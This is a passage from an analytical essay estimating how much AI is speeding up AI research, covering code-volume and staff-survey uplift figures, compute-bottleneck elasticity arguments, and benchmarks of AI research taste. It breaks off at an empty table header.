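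Anthropic considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Human review of code has become a bottleneck, and some of the new code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have paid an engineer to spend four years on them, so they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

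Code volume has also grown rapidly outside the AI companies. The hosting platform GitHub received about a billion code submissions in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate 14 times as high. It's hard to believe that programmers are producing 14 times as much useful software.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does. As Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. In this index, Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction in more than 90 percent of the work, but it does not yet work fully autonomously in any area. Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, according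 to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the field has no standard method for this and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

The index is useful evidence that delegation is spreading quickly, but it can't replace a measurement of uplift. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no human time and everything else went on as before, research labor would speed up by 1/(1−0.26), or 1.35-fold. This figure ignores the time people spend supervising Claude, which reduces the speedup, and Claude's help with tasks it doesn't lead, which increases it. Also, when AI makes some kind of task easier, people do more of it, so the share that AI leads rises even if research gets no faster.

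### From eight times the code to overall progress

The code count can be converted into uplift of research labor, given some assumptions. Kwa did this in July 2026, in a note with whose conclusion some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His simplest version assumes that

research output = (code)^c × (other work)^(1−c)

where c is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If other work stays the same and code increases by a factor M, research output increases by M^c. With M = 8 and c = 0.5, that is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The gain is equivalent to every researcher working 2.8 times as fast, which is worth more than having 2.8 times as many researchers.

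The same kind of formula gives the speedup in overall progress, which is the uplift of labor raised to the power of labor's share in producing research. Kwa cites a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that this share is about 0.55, which makes progress 1.77 times as fast. The share can also be estimated from spending. A company that spends well divides its money between researchers and chips so that the last dollar spent on each achieves the same amount, and then each input's share in producing research (its elasticity) equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which would make progress 1.4 times as fast. A labor share of 0.4, between these two estimates, gives a speedup of 2.8^0.4, or about 1.5.

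So eight times as much code might mean that algorithms improve one and a half times as fast. This figure is calculated from assumed exponents, and nobody has measured the actual effect. It is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had come "well short" of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress, although Anthropic hasn't published how it reached that conclusion.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. Overall progress always uses a labor share of 0.4.

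| Assumption | Research labor | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times the code, half of time spent coding | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Coding took 30 percent of time | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Coding took 70 percent of time | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Other work also goes 1.3 times as fast | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| The same, and AI's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.3 |
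| Only 2.5 times as much useful code | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Kokotajlo's estimate that coding is twice as fast | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Kwa's estimate depends heavily on the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. He chose one half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he is quite unsure of that figure.

Whether researchers have since changed how they divide their time matters little. If code is a poor substitute for other work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers with fast AI coders would shift their time to the work that now limits them, leaving 17 percent for coding. To produce eight times as much code, they would then have to code 23 times as fast. If code is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 2, they would spend 83 percent of their time on it and would need to code only 4.8 times as fast. Yet research output rises 2.75-fold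 in the first case and 2.91-fold in the second. The two effects cancel when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4, so the result is less robust when growth is far from that.

The AI Futures Model's preferred method starts from coding uplift, but the eightfold increase in code is consistent with coding uplift of either 5-fold or 23-fold. Kokotajlo's 20-fold threshold for an automated coder lies between the two, so the code count alone doesn't show whether Anthropic is far from the threshold or already past it. Data on how many hours its researchers now spend coding would narrow the range. If coding uplift is now 2-fold, as Kokotajlo estimates, most of the additional code is worth little.

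Kwa's conversion also doesn't fit easily with his own takeoff model. If coding was half the work, that model's 1/(1−f) limit implies that even infinitely fast coding could at most double research output. Kwa points out that, under such a strict limit, the amount of code couldn't have more than doubled either, because researchers would have no use for the rest. He takes the eightfold increase as evidence that code can partly replace other work. A researcher might test five ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. But this inference holds only if the extra code contributes to research.

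That assumption is the weakest. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. The 1.83 in the table is Kwa's central estimate from those data, which he admits is sketchy. He argues that longer code probably doesn't explain most of Anthropic's increase, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025 and output has more than tripled since then, though the newer models aren't much wordier. Researchers may also write code with little purpose because it has become easy or because it is fun. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

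Kwa still thinks that uplift of research labor at Anthropic is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but objects to inferring so much from a single metric. Rush notes that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the increase in real code is closer to 2.5-fold, and the argument for an uplift above 2 fails. His objection seems right about the code count. To justify a higher number, AI must also help with work other than coding, as the 4-fold answers of Anthropic's staff suggest. Taken literally as uplift of research labor, those answers would imply 1.7-fold overall progress.

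None of these figures includes growth in compute. According to Kwa, compute is tripling every year, which increases total research input about 1.6-fold a year even if labor input stays the same. A company's research can therefore speed up much more than it would from AI uplift alone.

### Comparison with *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster in early 2026. Around the end of that year, the company's older AI agent can double the pace, and in January 2027 a new one can triple it. These are speed-ups of overall progress, so the right comparison is the 1.5-fold estimate for the second quarter of 2026, not the 4-fold figure from the staff survey or the 8-fold figure from the code count.

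On that estimate, reality is a few months behind the scenario. On the more skeptical assumptions in the table, which give speedups of 1.1-fold to 1.3-fold, reality in mid-2026 had not reached the scenario's level for the start of the year. With a labor share of 0.4, doubling the pace of progress requires a 5.7-fold uplift in research labor, and tripling it requires almost 16-fold. With Greenblatt's labor share of 0.55, the required uplifts are 3.5-fold and 7.4-fold.

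AI Futures compared actual progress with *AI 2027* across a range of measures and found that it is going at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed, with uplift lagging well behind most of the other measures. Part of that lag arises because the forecasters now think AI was helping researchers less when the scenario began than they believed at the time. A lower starting level delays everything that follows, but it is only weak evidence of how quickly uplift grows from there.

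### Why growth tells more than the level

Models with very different takeoffs can have the same uplift today. The AI Futures Model takes the present uplift as an input, and any reasonable value is compatible with fast or slow improvement in research taste. In Forethought's simulation, the main jump in speed comes at full automation, so a 1.1-fold or 1.5-fold speed-up beforehand hardly constrains that jump. The models differ in how much more research gets done when AI improves by a given amount, which is part of what λ measures. Suppose two companies both have a 1.5-fold uplift today. If the same improvement in AI raises one to 1.6-fold and the other to 2.5-fold, the second has much stronger feedback.

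Growth is also less sensitive to exaggeration. Suppose Anthropic's staff always triple the excess over 1 when they estimate their uplift. Their reported rise from 1.25 to 4 would then be a true rise from 1.08 to 2, and the excess would have grown twelvefold either way. AI Futures makes this argument for using the surveys despite their bias. The argument fails if the exaggeration has grown over time, which could happen if people get more enthusiastic or the later survey reaches a different group.

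Reported growth rates still differ widely. The twelvefold increase among Anthropic's staff amounts to a doubling about every two months. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, so the gain over working without AI doubled about every seven months. They gave the 2025 figure from memory, which may have distorted it.

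The models probably account for part of the difference. Anthropic's staff had just received Mythos Preview, which was much more capable than the company's earlier trend predicted. AI Futures corrects for this by estimating when a model that good would have arrived on the old trend, which raises the doubling time to about three and a half months. Without this correction, an unusually large advance in AI would look like a stronger effect of AI on research.

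Uplift can also rise without any improvement in AI. METR found that people with more experience of AI tools report larger gains, and its respondents had used coding agents for only seven months on average, so some of the growth may come from learning to use them. Companies are also running far more AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding was 100 times as large in July 2026 as six months earlier. An estimate of the feedback has to separate these causes from better models, ideally by giving similar researchers AIs of different capability for the same work, and Cunningham and colleagues propose randomized trials that would do this. For now they divide the reported gain by the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score for a model's capability, and get about 9 percent more productivity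 per point since early 2025. This estimate uses the 4-fold survey figure, which they consider very likely too high.

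## Can more AI labor make up for limited experiment compute?

If research labor speeds up only two- or threefold, a fixed labor share, such as 0.4, is a reasonable way to estimate the effect on overall progress. But full automation could multiply research labor a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays nearly the same. The labor share might then shrink, and how much it shrinks depends on how easily labor can replace experiments.

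### The ceiling on research speed

Economists usually describe this kind of replacement with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For research effort R, experiment compute K and research labor L, it reads:

R = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labor, and ρ sets how easily one replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1−ρ). Economists call the inputs substitutes when ρ is positive (σ above 1) and complements when ρ is negative (σ below 1). If they are complements, the scarcer input eventually limits research. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), the Cobb–Douglas function, which METR and Forethought use in their takeoff models.

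Suppose K and L both equal 1 today, so R is also 1. If ρ is negative and labor grows without limit while compute stays fixed, the labor term approaches zero and R approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, research could be at most 0.5^(−5) = 32 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers were added. The table shows the speed of research with compute fixed, also with equal weights.

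| Research labor | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 5.7 |

The columns hardly differ until labor has grown about tenfold, so small changes in labor say little about ρ.

The weights also matter a lot, though they get less attention than ρ. At ρ = −0.2, lowering labor's weight from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the ceiling from 32 to 13. Raising the weight to 0.55, the labor share Greenblatt suggests, increases the ceiling to 54.

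### What a ceiling does to the feedback loop

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the CES function inside the growth equation. They hold experiment compute constant and let AI labor grow in proportion to software efficiency, as Forethought does in its simulation. The feedback parameter λ then equals labor's current share in producing research, reduced by a factor for duplicated work. With a Cobb–Douglas function, this share is constant. Otherwise, as labor becomes abundant, the share rises towards 1 if σ is above 1, which strengthens the feedback, and falls towards zero if σ is below 1, so λ also falls towards zero.

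Any acceleration must then end, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves (a negative β). In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Acceleration could end early. Suppose researchers never duplicate each other's work, the weights are equal, and β is 0.3, the bottom of Kwa's range. Progress then accelerates as long as labor's share exceeds 0.3. The share falls to 0.3 once labor has grown 8-fold if ρ = −0.4, or about 70-fold if ρ = −0.2.

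Full automation might multiply labor by more than that at once. Forethought's simulation starts with a 900-fold increase. Under these assumptions, progress would jump to about ten times its old speed at ρ = −0.2, or five times at ρ = −0.4, and then slow down rather than accelerate. But at ten times the old speed, a year's worth of progress takes only about five weeks.

### The argument from manufacturing

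Most estimates of σ come from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used one from US manufacturing. The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital there is 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI's researchers argued that complementarity this strong would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson, responding in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), wasn't sure how they got that figure, but it is close to the 8-fold limit calculated above. He was told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, the corresponding limits range from about 2-fold to 100-fold.

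Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to full automation. Economists typically work with data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, and nobody has tested the CES function over the several orders of magnitude that full automation would involve. This is a good reason to distrust Epoch AI's calculation, but not to expect a higher ρ, because the bottleneck could also be tighter than the formula implies.

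Davidson also notes that long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero than short-run ones. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks, while human organizations take years. That seems optimistic, since the AI researchers would need to run experiments to find out which new methods work.

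His stronger arguments are about how AI research differs from a factory. Manufacturing data measure the number of workers but not the effect of making each worker smarter or faster at thinking, and smarter researchers might choose better experiments as well as run more of them. With abundant labor, AI companies could also optimize every layer of the software, run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. And AI companies need only one way to improve AI that uses little compute, whereas under the CES function, progress stalls when either input runs short.

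To estimate ρ, Forethought asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers worked on today's chips. Davidson finds a speedup below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He discussed the possibilities with AI researchers, but the range still expresses an intuition about the maximum speedup, so it isn't independent evidence for that maximum. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

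Davidson adds that the difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 matters little until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. This is roughly right for the initial jump, which after a thousandfold increase in labor would be 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold at ρ = 0. But it understates the effect on what happens next. At ρ = −0.2, the same increase in labor reduces labor's share from 50 percent to 20 percent, so the feedback is less than half as strong as at ρ = 0.

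### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself, from how companies respond to prices. If companies minimize their costs, the CES function implies

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. At σ = 0.5 the company would use about 3 times as much compute per researcher, at σ = 1 ten times as much, and at σ = 2 a hundred times as much.

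Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that AI did no research in that period. Headcounts include staff who don't do research. The wages come partly from financial statements and partly from job postings and salary websites, and the compute prices are rental rates for chips. The weakest variable is research compute, for which they had almost no data. They set it to one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

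With total research compute as the input, they estimate σ at 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 when they allow for errors in the data. If this estimate is right, labor and compute are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an acceleration.

They also estimate a version in which the relevant input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training run, which they calculate by dividing research compute by training compute. In this version, they estimate σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 allowing for data errors). The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company also runs more near-frontier experiments.

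Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies increased compute per employee by an even larger factor, as they would if compute could easily replace labor. But training runs grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as they would if labor couldn't replace them.

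The table gives the main estimates and several checks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with total research compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
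| Local wages used to isolate changes in labor costs | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but for total compute, the estimate of 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it, which implies a ceiling of about 330-fold with equal weights. It is also too close to 1 to exclude a Cobb–Douglas function. How the price is calculated matters because better algorithms make experiments cheaper even when chip prices stay the same. If the price of experiments fell faster than rental rates did, companies responded less strongly to it than the main estimate implies.

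The frontier estimate has a more basic problem because research compute is always one third of training compute in its data. Every company can therefore run exactly a third of a frontier-sized experiment every year. Since this number never varies, only headcounts, prices and training compute determine the result. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

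In its favor, they argue that controlling for training compute changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't have happened if total compute were the right input. But the assumed ratio weakens this test too, because it puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that experiments would help the debate more than further analysis of existing data. The most direct experiment would give teams randomized amounts of labor and compute.

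### When better software makes experiments cheaper

The CES function gives the speed of research for a given amount of labor and compute. It does not model how those amounts change as the research succeeds, and whether a takeoff accelerates depends on those changes.

Forethought points out that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. AI labor and experiments then both grow with software efficiency. Doubling both inputs doubles the output of a CES function at any value of ρ, so the ceiling disappears. Labor's share also drops out of λ, leaving only the factor for duplicated work.

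In an intermediate case, the compute needed per experiment might fall more slowly than the compute needed for AI labor. Suppose the duplication factor is 0.6 and β is 0.5. If the number of experiments grows as fast as AI labor, λ is 0.6 and progress accelerates. If ρ is negative and each doubling of software efficiency doubles AI labor but allows only 41 percent more experiments, λ eventually falls to 0.3 and progress slows. To sustain the acceleration, each doubling would have to allow at least 78 percent more experiments.

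A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter. If a company uses more efficient algorithms to train a more capable model, it also has to test new ideas on more capable models. The efficiency gain cancels out, as Whitfill and Wu note, and the ceiling returns because the number of near-frontier experiments depends only on how the company divides its chips between research and training. The company could keep its largest model at the same capability for a while and run more experiments, but then the AI doing the research would stop getting smarter.

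Davidson replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though near-frontier experiments became scarcer because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero, but weaker evidence against mild complementarity, since the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

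Davidson also expects companies to learn what works at full scale from smaller and smaller experiments. Henry Josephson, of the University of Chicago's XLab, reported in 2025 that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. If that continues, the number of useful experiments will grow more slowly than software efficiency, though not necessarily as slowly as the frontier version implies.

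### How companies divide their research spending

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on serving users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only 9.6 percent of the $5 billion to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

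The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess that OpenAI spread its research compute costs over two years. But Denain and Wu find a similar pattern in the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final runs took 22.6 and 12.3 percent. Final runs may make up a higher share of the computation actually performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

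By this measure, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assume that research used a third as much compute as training. Part of the gap must come from definitions, since "training" in the press report they relied on probably includes more than final runs. The size of the ratio between research and training compute wouldn't affect their estimates of σ if it had stayed the same since 2014, but there is no evidence that it did.

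OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research and development used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024, because serving users took more. Spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, Epoch AI found. OpenAI's experiment compute has therefore probably been growing quickly, but more slowly than its total compute.

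Within research, AI labor has started to compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of its new models, reports that over six months the share of research compute used for internal coding rose 100-fold and the amount of text that AI agents processed across the company rose roughly 22-fold. The share must have started at 1 percent or less. If it started at 0.05 percent, for example, it reached 5 percent, but OpenAI published neither the starting nor the final share. OpenAI also cautions that such numbers don't measure research progress on their own. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what any AI company spends on running AI for research.

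If OpenAI divides its compute well, a larger share for coding agents means that additional AI labor now contributes more to its research. But the company sets that share based on what it believes about AI labor, so it would also give the agents more chips if it overestimated them.

### What the models expect of these shares

In all the models, companies spend more on AI labor as AI takes over more of the research, so the 100-fold increase doesn't favor fast or slow takeoff. A better test is how spending on all research labor, human and AI, changes relative to spending on experiments. If labor becomes ten times cheaper relative to an experiment, a cost-minimizing company multiplies the ratio of labor spending to experiment spending by 10^(σ−1). In the table, labor starts at half of total spending.

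| σ | Where the value comes from | Labor's share after it becomes ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, total compute | 97 percent |
| 1 | METR and Forethought | 50 percent |
| 0.87 | AI Futures Model | 43 percent |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing | 33 percent |
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | 9 percent |

In METR's and Forethought's equations, AI's share of spending can grow only as much as the share spent on human salaries shrinks, and the share spent on experiments stays the same. In the AI Futures Model, where the elasticity applies to coding labor, companies would slowly shift money towards experiments as coding gets cheaper. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast and Davidson's 2023 model imply a shift in the same direction, while *GATE* includes no prediction about this.

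These predictions hold only if labor gets cheaper relative to experiments. If better software reduces the cost of both equally, the shares stay the same at any value of σ. Someone who saw stable shares could therefore mistake complements for a Cobb–Douglas function, unless they also knew how much the cost of a useful experiment had fallen. Automation could also change the weights by making new kinds of research possible.

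Even with good cost data, a few years of spending figures probably wouldn't be enough to distinguish the AI Futures Model from METR's, since a tenfold change in relative cost moves labor's share by only seven percentage points. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are much further apart. Two or three years of figures might be enough to rule out at least one of those estimates if a company published the cost of a typical experiment and its spending on researchers, on running AI for them, and on experiments.

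## Can better research judgment replace running experiments?

When a shortage of chips limits the number of experiments, researchers with better judgment, or "research taste", can still learn more from each one. In the AI Futures Model, doubling research taste has the same effect as doubling the number of experiments but requires no extra chips, which is why the model's fastest takeoffs depend on taste.

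Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month and learns something useful from 10 of them. It could get 20 useful results by doubling its chips, or by choosing experiments well enough that one in five is useful. But better choices alone can't increase the number of useful results more than tenfold, because the company can still run only 100 experiments. To improve further, its researchers would have to learn more from each result or think of better experiments.

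### When taste alone speeds up progress

With T for taste, N for the number of experiments run per month and C for training compute, the mechanism is:

R = T × N, with T proportional to (C × S)^m

The exponent m is the elasticity of taste with respect to effective compute. If training compute and the number of experiments stay fixed, R is proportional to S^m, so m is the part of λ that comes from taste. Improvements in taste alone accelerate progress if m is greater than β.

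The model's developers estimate m indirectly, from the advantage of top researchers over median ones and from the taste slope, their term for the speed at which AI taste improves. Since August 2026, Lifland's medians have been a 4-fold advantage and a taste slope of 2.3. AI Futures Project gives 4-fold and 3 for Kokotajlo, and 4.35-fold and 2.69 for Brendan Halstead, another developer.

The slope seems to measure how many standard deviations of human taste AI gains from a year of progress at the recent pace, which is about 15 points on the ECI. If so, Kokotajlo's numbers imply that AI's taste improves 3.8-fold a year and doubles about every 8 ECI points. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives the same figure for his parameters.

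If β is 0.32, taste must double at least about every 9 ECI points for progress to accelerate. Halstead and Kokotajlo estimate slightly faster doubling than that, while Lifland estimates slightly slower doubling, every 10 points. The developers' estimates are therefore close but on opposite sides of the threshold.

These estimates were based only on expert judgment until this year. Lifland raised his after seeing early results from *TasteVal*, an evaluation by the research group P-Zero Research. The same results influenced Halstead, while Kokotajlo did not change his estimates because they were already high enough. The three sets of estimates are therefore far from independent.

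### Picking the better next step

Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were using Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, showed several Claude models the work up to that moment, and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

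Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64 percent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than they do. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If that rate applies to Mythos Preview, researchers would have to go wrong in about two thirds of their decisions for the model to win half of all comparisons. The judge knew the outcome, which probably exaggerates the difference between the two sets by making the researcher's moves look worse in the first and better in the second. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either number, because all the models were tested on the same moments.

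Models do worse when they have to judge whole proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, while other researchers agreed on an estimated 77 percent. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

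But the researchers' preferences are an unreliable standard. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77 percent by having them talk through their disagreements, then keeping only strongly held preferences and pairs whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers may have been wrong about some of them.

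### The same progress with less compute

Better judgment can replace experiments if it lets researchers make the same progress with fewer of them. Someone could prefer Claude's suggestion every time without knowing whether it would save one experiment or a hundred. Finding out requires having different people or models work on the same problem with a limited experiment budget, then comparing their progress.

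Giving AI its own research project isn't enough to show whether better judgment can replace experiments, either. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model can do when trained on correct answers. The agents, which designed all their own experiments, closed 97 percent. But they worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, so they may have done better by running more experiments rather than by choosing better ones. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

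*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of choosing which experiment to run. Its research agent writes 15 candidate programs at each step but can run only one, which it normally picks at random. In the experiment, the language model that wrote the candidates also compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran the winner. On 20 machine learning tasks with 24 hours on one chip, this raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 is the best published result. Letting the model run small pilot experiments before choosing raised the score to 0.729, even though the pilots used some of the 24 hours. Both versions took about 15 hours to do as well as random choice did in 24, so better choices had about the same effect as 1.6 times as much compute.

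Foster and colleagues also tried running all 15 candidates at each step and keeping the one with the best validation score, without counting the time spent on the other 14. This reached only 0.748, so the chooser with pilots had achieved 70 percent of the improvement possible from always picking the best-scoring candidate. Much larger gains would have to come from better candidates, or from picking candidates that look worse at first but lead to better results later.

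### *TasteVal*

*TasteVal* measures both the choice of experiments and the ideas behind them. It has eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The AI or human researcher decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code for every researcher. Each researcher gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip that AI companies use for training, and can run only one experiment at a time.

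Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final score. This multiplier almost exactly matches the AI Futures Model's definition of taste. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead supported the design of the evaluation, which helps explain why it measures the quantity their model needs.

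Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had multipliers of 1.7 and 1.6, but their intervals include 1. In the early results that the forecasters saw in August, Claude Opus 5 was about as good as the experts, and its published multiplier is 1.3. From 2023 to December 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 5 months.

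The final scores improved much more steadily. Jaffe and Sherburn rescaled them so that a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. By this measure, model performance has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no statistically significant acceleration, and Opus 5.5 scores 1.14. The two results are compatible because scores rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better result can take a lot more compute to reach. This also means that the compute multiplier can jump when a model passes a score at which the expert made little progress for many hours. I trust the sudden acceleration less than the finding that the best models now choose experiments about as well as good researchers on such tasks.

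More thinking can also replace experiments. Opus 5 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning effort and 1.29 at its highest. Forcing it to think even longer between experiments made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient again, though the interval includes no gain. *TasteVal* doesn't count this thinking as compute. At the prices Jaffe and Sherburn use, an average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, of which the 40 chip hours accounted for $100 and the AI models for most of the rest. On tasks this small, the thinking can cost more than the experiments it saves. A single experiment at a leading company can use thousands of chips, so the cost of thinking matters much less there.

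### What the tasks leave out

*TasteVal* gives every researcher a clear score to improve, which real research often lacks. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models with the scoring method and validation data hidden. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the much weaker Opus 4.5. The experts never attempted this harder version, so the models' performance relative to experts may not have fallen. Since both multipliers fell by about half, there is no sign that taste improves more slowly when the goal is unclear, but two models and four tasks are too few to establish a trend.

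The models also succeeded without new ideas. An AI classifier found that every component of the 540 final submissions already existed in the literature. The better runs mostly combined known methods. The experts didn't invent anything either, so the tasks may not require new ideas, or 40 hours on one chip may be too little to produce them.

A bigger omission is the choice of problem. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, and companies still seem to choose them for their AI agents. *rTaste* (2026) cites a METR risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Opus 5 did about as well as the best experts on *TasteVal* but was near chance at judging safety proposals, which suggests that skill at one kind of judgment doesn't guarantee skill at another. One of *TASTE*'s creators, discussing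 it on the forum LessWrong, expects developers to build benchmarks for research that is easy to verify and to optimize their models for those benchmarks. Models' taste in choosing problems could then fall further behind their skill at easily verified research.

### What the results imply for takeoff

The table converts the estimates into m, assuming that 15 ECI points correspond to about a 35-fold increase in effective compute, as the developers' slopes and the earlier values of λ imply. The last column uses a β of 0.32 and counts only improvements in taste.

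| Estimate | ECI points per doubling of taste | m | Time for each doubling of software compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
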